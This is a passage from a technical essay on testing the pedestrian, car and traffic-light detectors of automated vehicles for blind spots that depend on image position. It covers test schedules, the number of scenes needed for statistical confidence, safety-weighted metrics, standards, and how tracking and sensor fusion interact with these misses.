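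This schedule still does not test every alignment at every place. Doing so would take 576 × 1,024 = 589,824 runs, or 49 minutes per scene, which is practical for a few important scenes. Adding half-pixel shifts to the shorter schedule increases its running time from three minutes to twelve. These figures apply only if the detector receives the frame at full size. If the software first shrinks the frame to a third of its width, one stride covers 96 camera pixels, and the fine steps have to grow from 5 camera pixels to 15.

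Many of the 576 positions are unrealistic for a given class, such as a pedestrian in the sky. On a flat road, the image row of a pedestrian's feet determines their distance and therefore their height in the image, so the tester can replace the 18 rows with 18 distances and scale the pedestrian to match each one. For traffic lights, most of the rows should be above the horizon.

Five milliseconds per frame is realistic for a small detector on a good graphics card, but not for a large one in a car. On two of Nvidia's Jetson boards, Taherin and colleagues measured 50.9 and 111.5 milliseconds per frame for YOLO26x. At those speeds, the 36,864 runs would take 31 and 68 minutes. A developer could run the full test on a server and repeat a sample of it on the car's computer, where different number formats or resizing code may change the output.

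### Why one scene is not enough

36,864 runs look like a large sample, but they all show the same object on the same road in the same light. A pedestrian in dark clothes in front of a dark hedge may be hard to find at every offset. The standard formula for clustered samples estimates how many independent observations the runs are worth:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of runs and ρ is the correlation between two runs from the same scene. With ρ = 0.5, the 36,864 runs are worth 2 independent observations, and with ρ = 0.1 they are worth 10. More offsets show more precisely where the detector fails in this scene, but they say almost nothing about other scenes.

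The number of scenes therefore limits what the test can establish. If a detector passes in all of n randomly chosen scenes, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that fewer than 1 in 100 scenes contain a dangerous blind spot, the test needs about 300 scenes without a failure. To show fewer than 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000. At three minutes per scene, 300 scenes take about 15 hours for one class, so nine classes take just under six days on one machine.

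The scenes also have to differ in ways that affect detection. The system that Mishra and colleagues built reached an AP50 of 56.6 on unlit country roads, compared with 73.1 on all their videos. In Mütze and colleagues' generated street scenes, one detector's blind areas lay in different parts of the road from scene to scene.

Searching for failures instead of sampling evenly can save a tester time, but as with MetaOD's search, the resulting failure rate does not apply to ordinary driving. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, inserted cars into 200 road scenes and checked whether the system still found every original object as well as the new car. When the cars were inserted at random positions on the road, four systems missed 72 objects on average. When the program kept only the insertions that increased the errors, they missed 108. The test should therefore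 use an even sample to estimate failure rates and the search only to find faults.

### What to report

The report for each class should lead with the worst regions. For each scene, it should give the lowest detection rate over any connected group of cells, the position and size of that group, and the object size at which the failure occurred. Averages over scenes can follow, as long as the report also gives the number of scenes with a failing region.

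The width of a failing region is more useful to a safety engineer when converted from pixels into time. Suppose the region is 60 pixels wide and a pedestrian walks across it at 1.5 m/s, 20 metres from a stationary car. The pedestrian's image moves at 75 pixels a second, so the detector misses them for 0.8 seconds, or 24 frames. The tester can draw realistic paths through the position map and report the longest run of misses on each, which can be compared directly with the longest run of misses in real video.

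### Weighing objects by danger

Some researchers have replaced AP with scores that penalize dangerous misses more heavily. One is the comprehensive safety metric (CSM), which Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues first presented at a conference in 2020 and describe in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025). It combines the quality of detections and tracks with the time the system needs to find an object and the consequences of a collision. Missing an object on a collision course multiplies the score by 0.9 if the impact would do almost no harm, by 0.5 if it would probably injure someone seriously, and by 0 if it would probably kill. CSM also requires more accurate boxes for near objects than for distant ones. mAP tends to do the opposite, because a one-pixel error lowers it most on small boxes.

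Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, give each missed object a weight w, the product of its criticality c and the severity of a collision. The criticality runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how soon the two would meet. The severity comes from accident statistics. By their formulas, hitting a 40-year-old pedestrian has a severity of 0.64 at 50 km/h and 0.27 at 30 km/h. The score for objects is

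S = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + …) / (16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + …),

where the most dangerous object counts 16 times and the next one 4 times. Suppose there are four road users, with criticalities of 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and the detector misses only the most critical, whose severity is 0.9. Recall is 0.75, but the score is 1 − 14.4/18.2 = 0.21. In one simulated crash, a vehicle approached from the left and the detector never found it. The object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 as the two cars approached each other, while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

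Neither metric tests shifts. Both score each object only where it happens to be, so a detected pedestrian counts in full even if the detector would have missed them one pixel further left. The EPSM experiments could not have shown position effects, because their simulated detector's chance of finding an object depended on distance, not on position in the frame. A tester could still combine the metrics with a position map by multiplying the miss rate in each cell by the criticality and severity of an object at that place and distance. This would give a large weight to a blind spot in the column of a crossing cyclist and none to a blind spot in the sky.

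Two international documents bear on whether a manufacturer has to run such tests. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the system is broken, such as a detector missing a pedestrian because of where the pedestrian falls in the image. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is uncertain whether either explicitly requires coverage of image positions. Even if neither does, a manufacturer that has to argue that its detector is safe under the conditions it will meet could hardly leave out the object's position.

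### Do tracking and other sensors make this unnecessary?

A test that counted every one-frame miss as a danger would be too strict, because a car does not act on single frames. A tracker remembers objects and predicts where they will be, so it can bridge a one-frame miss on a car that the system has followed for seconds. The four points that Taherin and colleagues gained by filling gaps support this. Radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, may also see what the camera's detector has lost.

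Their program bridges a gap only for an object that it has already confirmed and that the detector last found with a confidence of at least 0.5, and only for two frames in a row. At the five frames a second of their clips, that is 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 metres. Windows of five or eight frames lowered the accuracy because outdated boxes stayed in the output. The program cannot fill in a missed detection of a pedestrian who has just stepped out from behind a van, because it has no track for that pedestrian yet.

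Trackers can even add misses. When Mishra and colleagues attached their tracker and its filtering rules to another sign detector, recall of the sign classes fell from 66.9% to 58.0%, partly because the tracker did not output 7.4% of the boxes, mostly weak ones on tracks it had not yet confirmed. Chen and colleagues suppress every track until it is more than ten frames long, which removes false alarms but delays the first report of a real person by about a third of a second at 30 frames a second.

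Misses caused by position also tend to last longer than one frame, because an object near the car's path hardly moves in the picture while it is far away. If a person stands one metre to the side of the path, their image moves sideways by only 8 pixels while the car drives from 80 to 49 metres away, which takes 2.2 seconds at 50 km/h. The person also grows in the picture, which may end the miss, but their horizontal alignment with the grid changes very slowly. When a car waits at a crossing and a pedestrian stands still in front of it, only sensor noise changes between frames, so a miss can last as long as both stay there.

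Whether other sensors can make up for a camera's miss depends on the object and the system's design. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing*, report that automated cars often combine camera, radar and lidar to detect objects, but often use the camera alone for lanes and traffic lights. Lidar can locate a traffic light but cannot tell whether it is red. Gao and colleagues describe systems that use boxes from the camera image to select which lidar data to search for an object. If the camera's detector returns no box for a pedestrian, the system never searches the lidar points that the pedestrian reflected. Of the four systems that missed an average of 72 inserted or existing objects, three combined camera and lidar.

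The objection is therefore a reason to test at two levels. Position maps of the detector alone show where it misses objects and how long the misses could last. The tester can then replay the worst paths frame by frame through the complete system, including its tracker and other sensors, and count how many misses reach the part that decides whether to brake.
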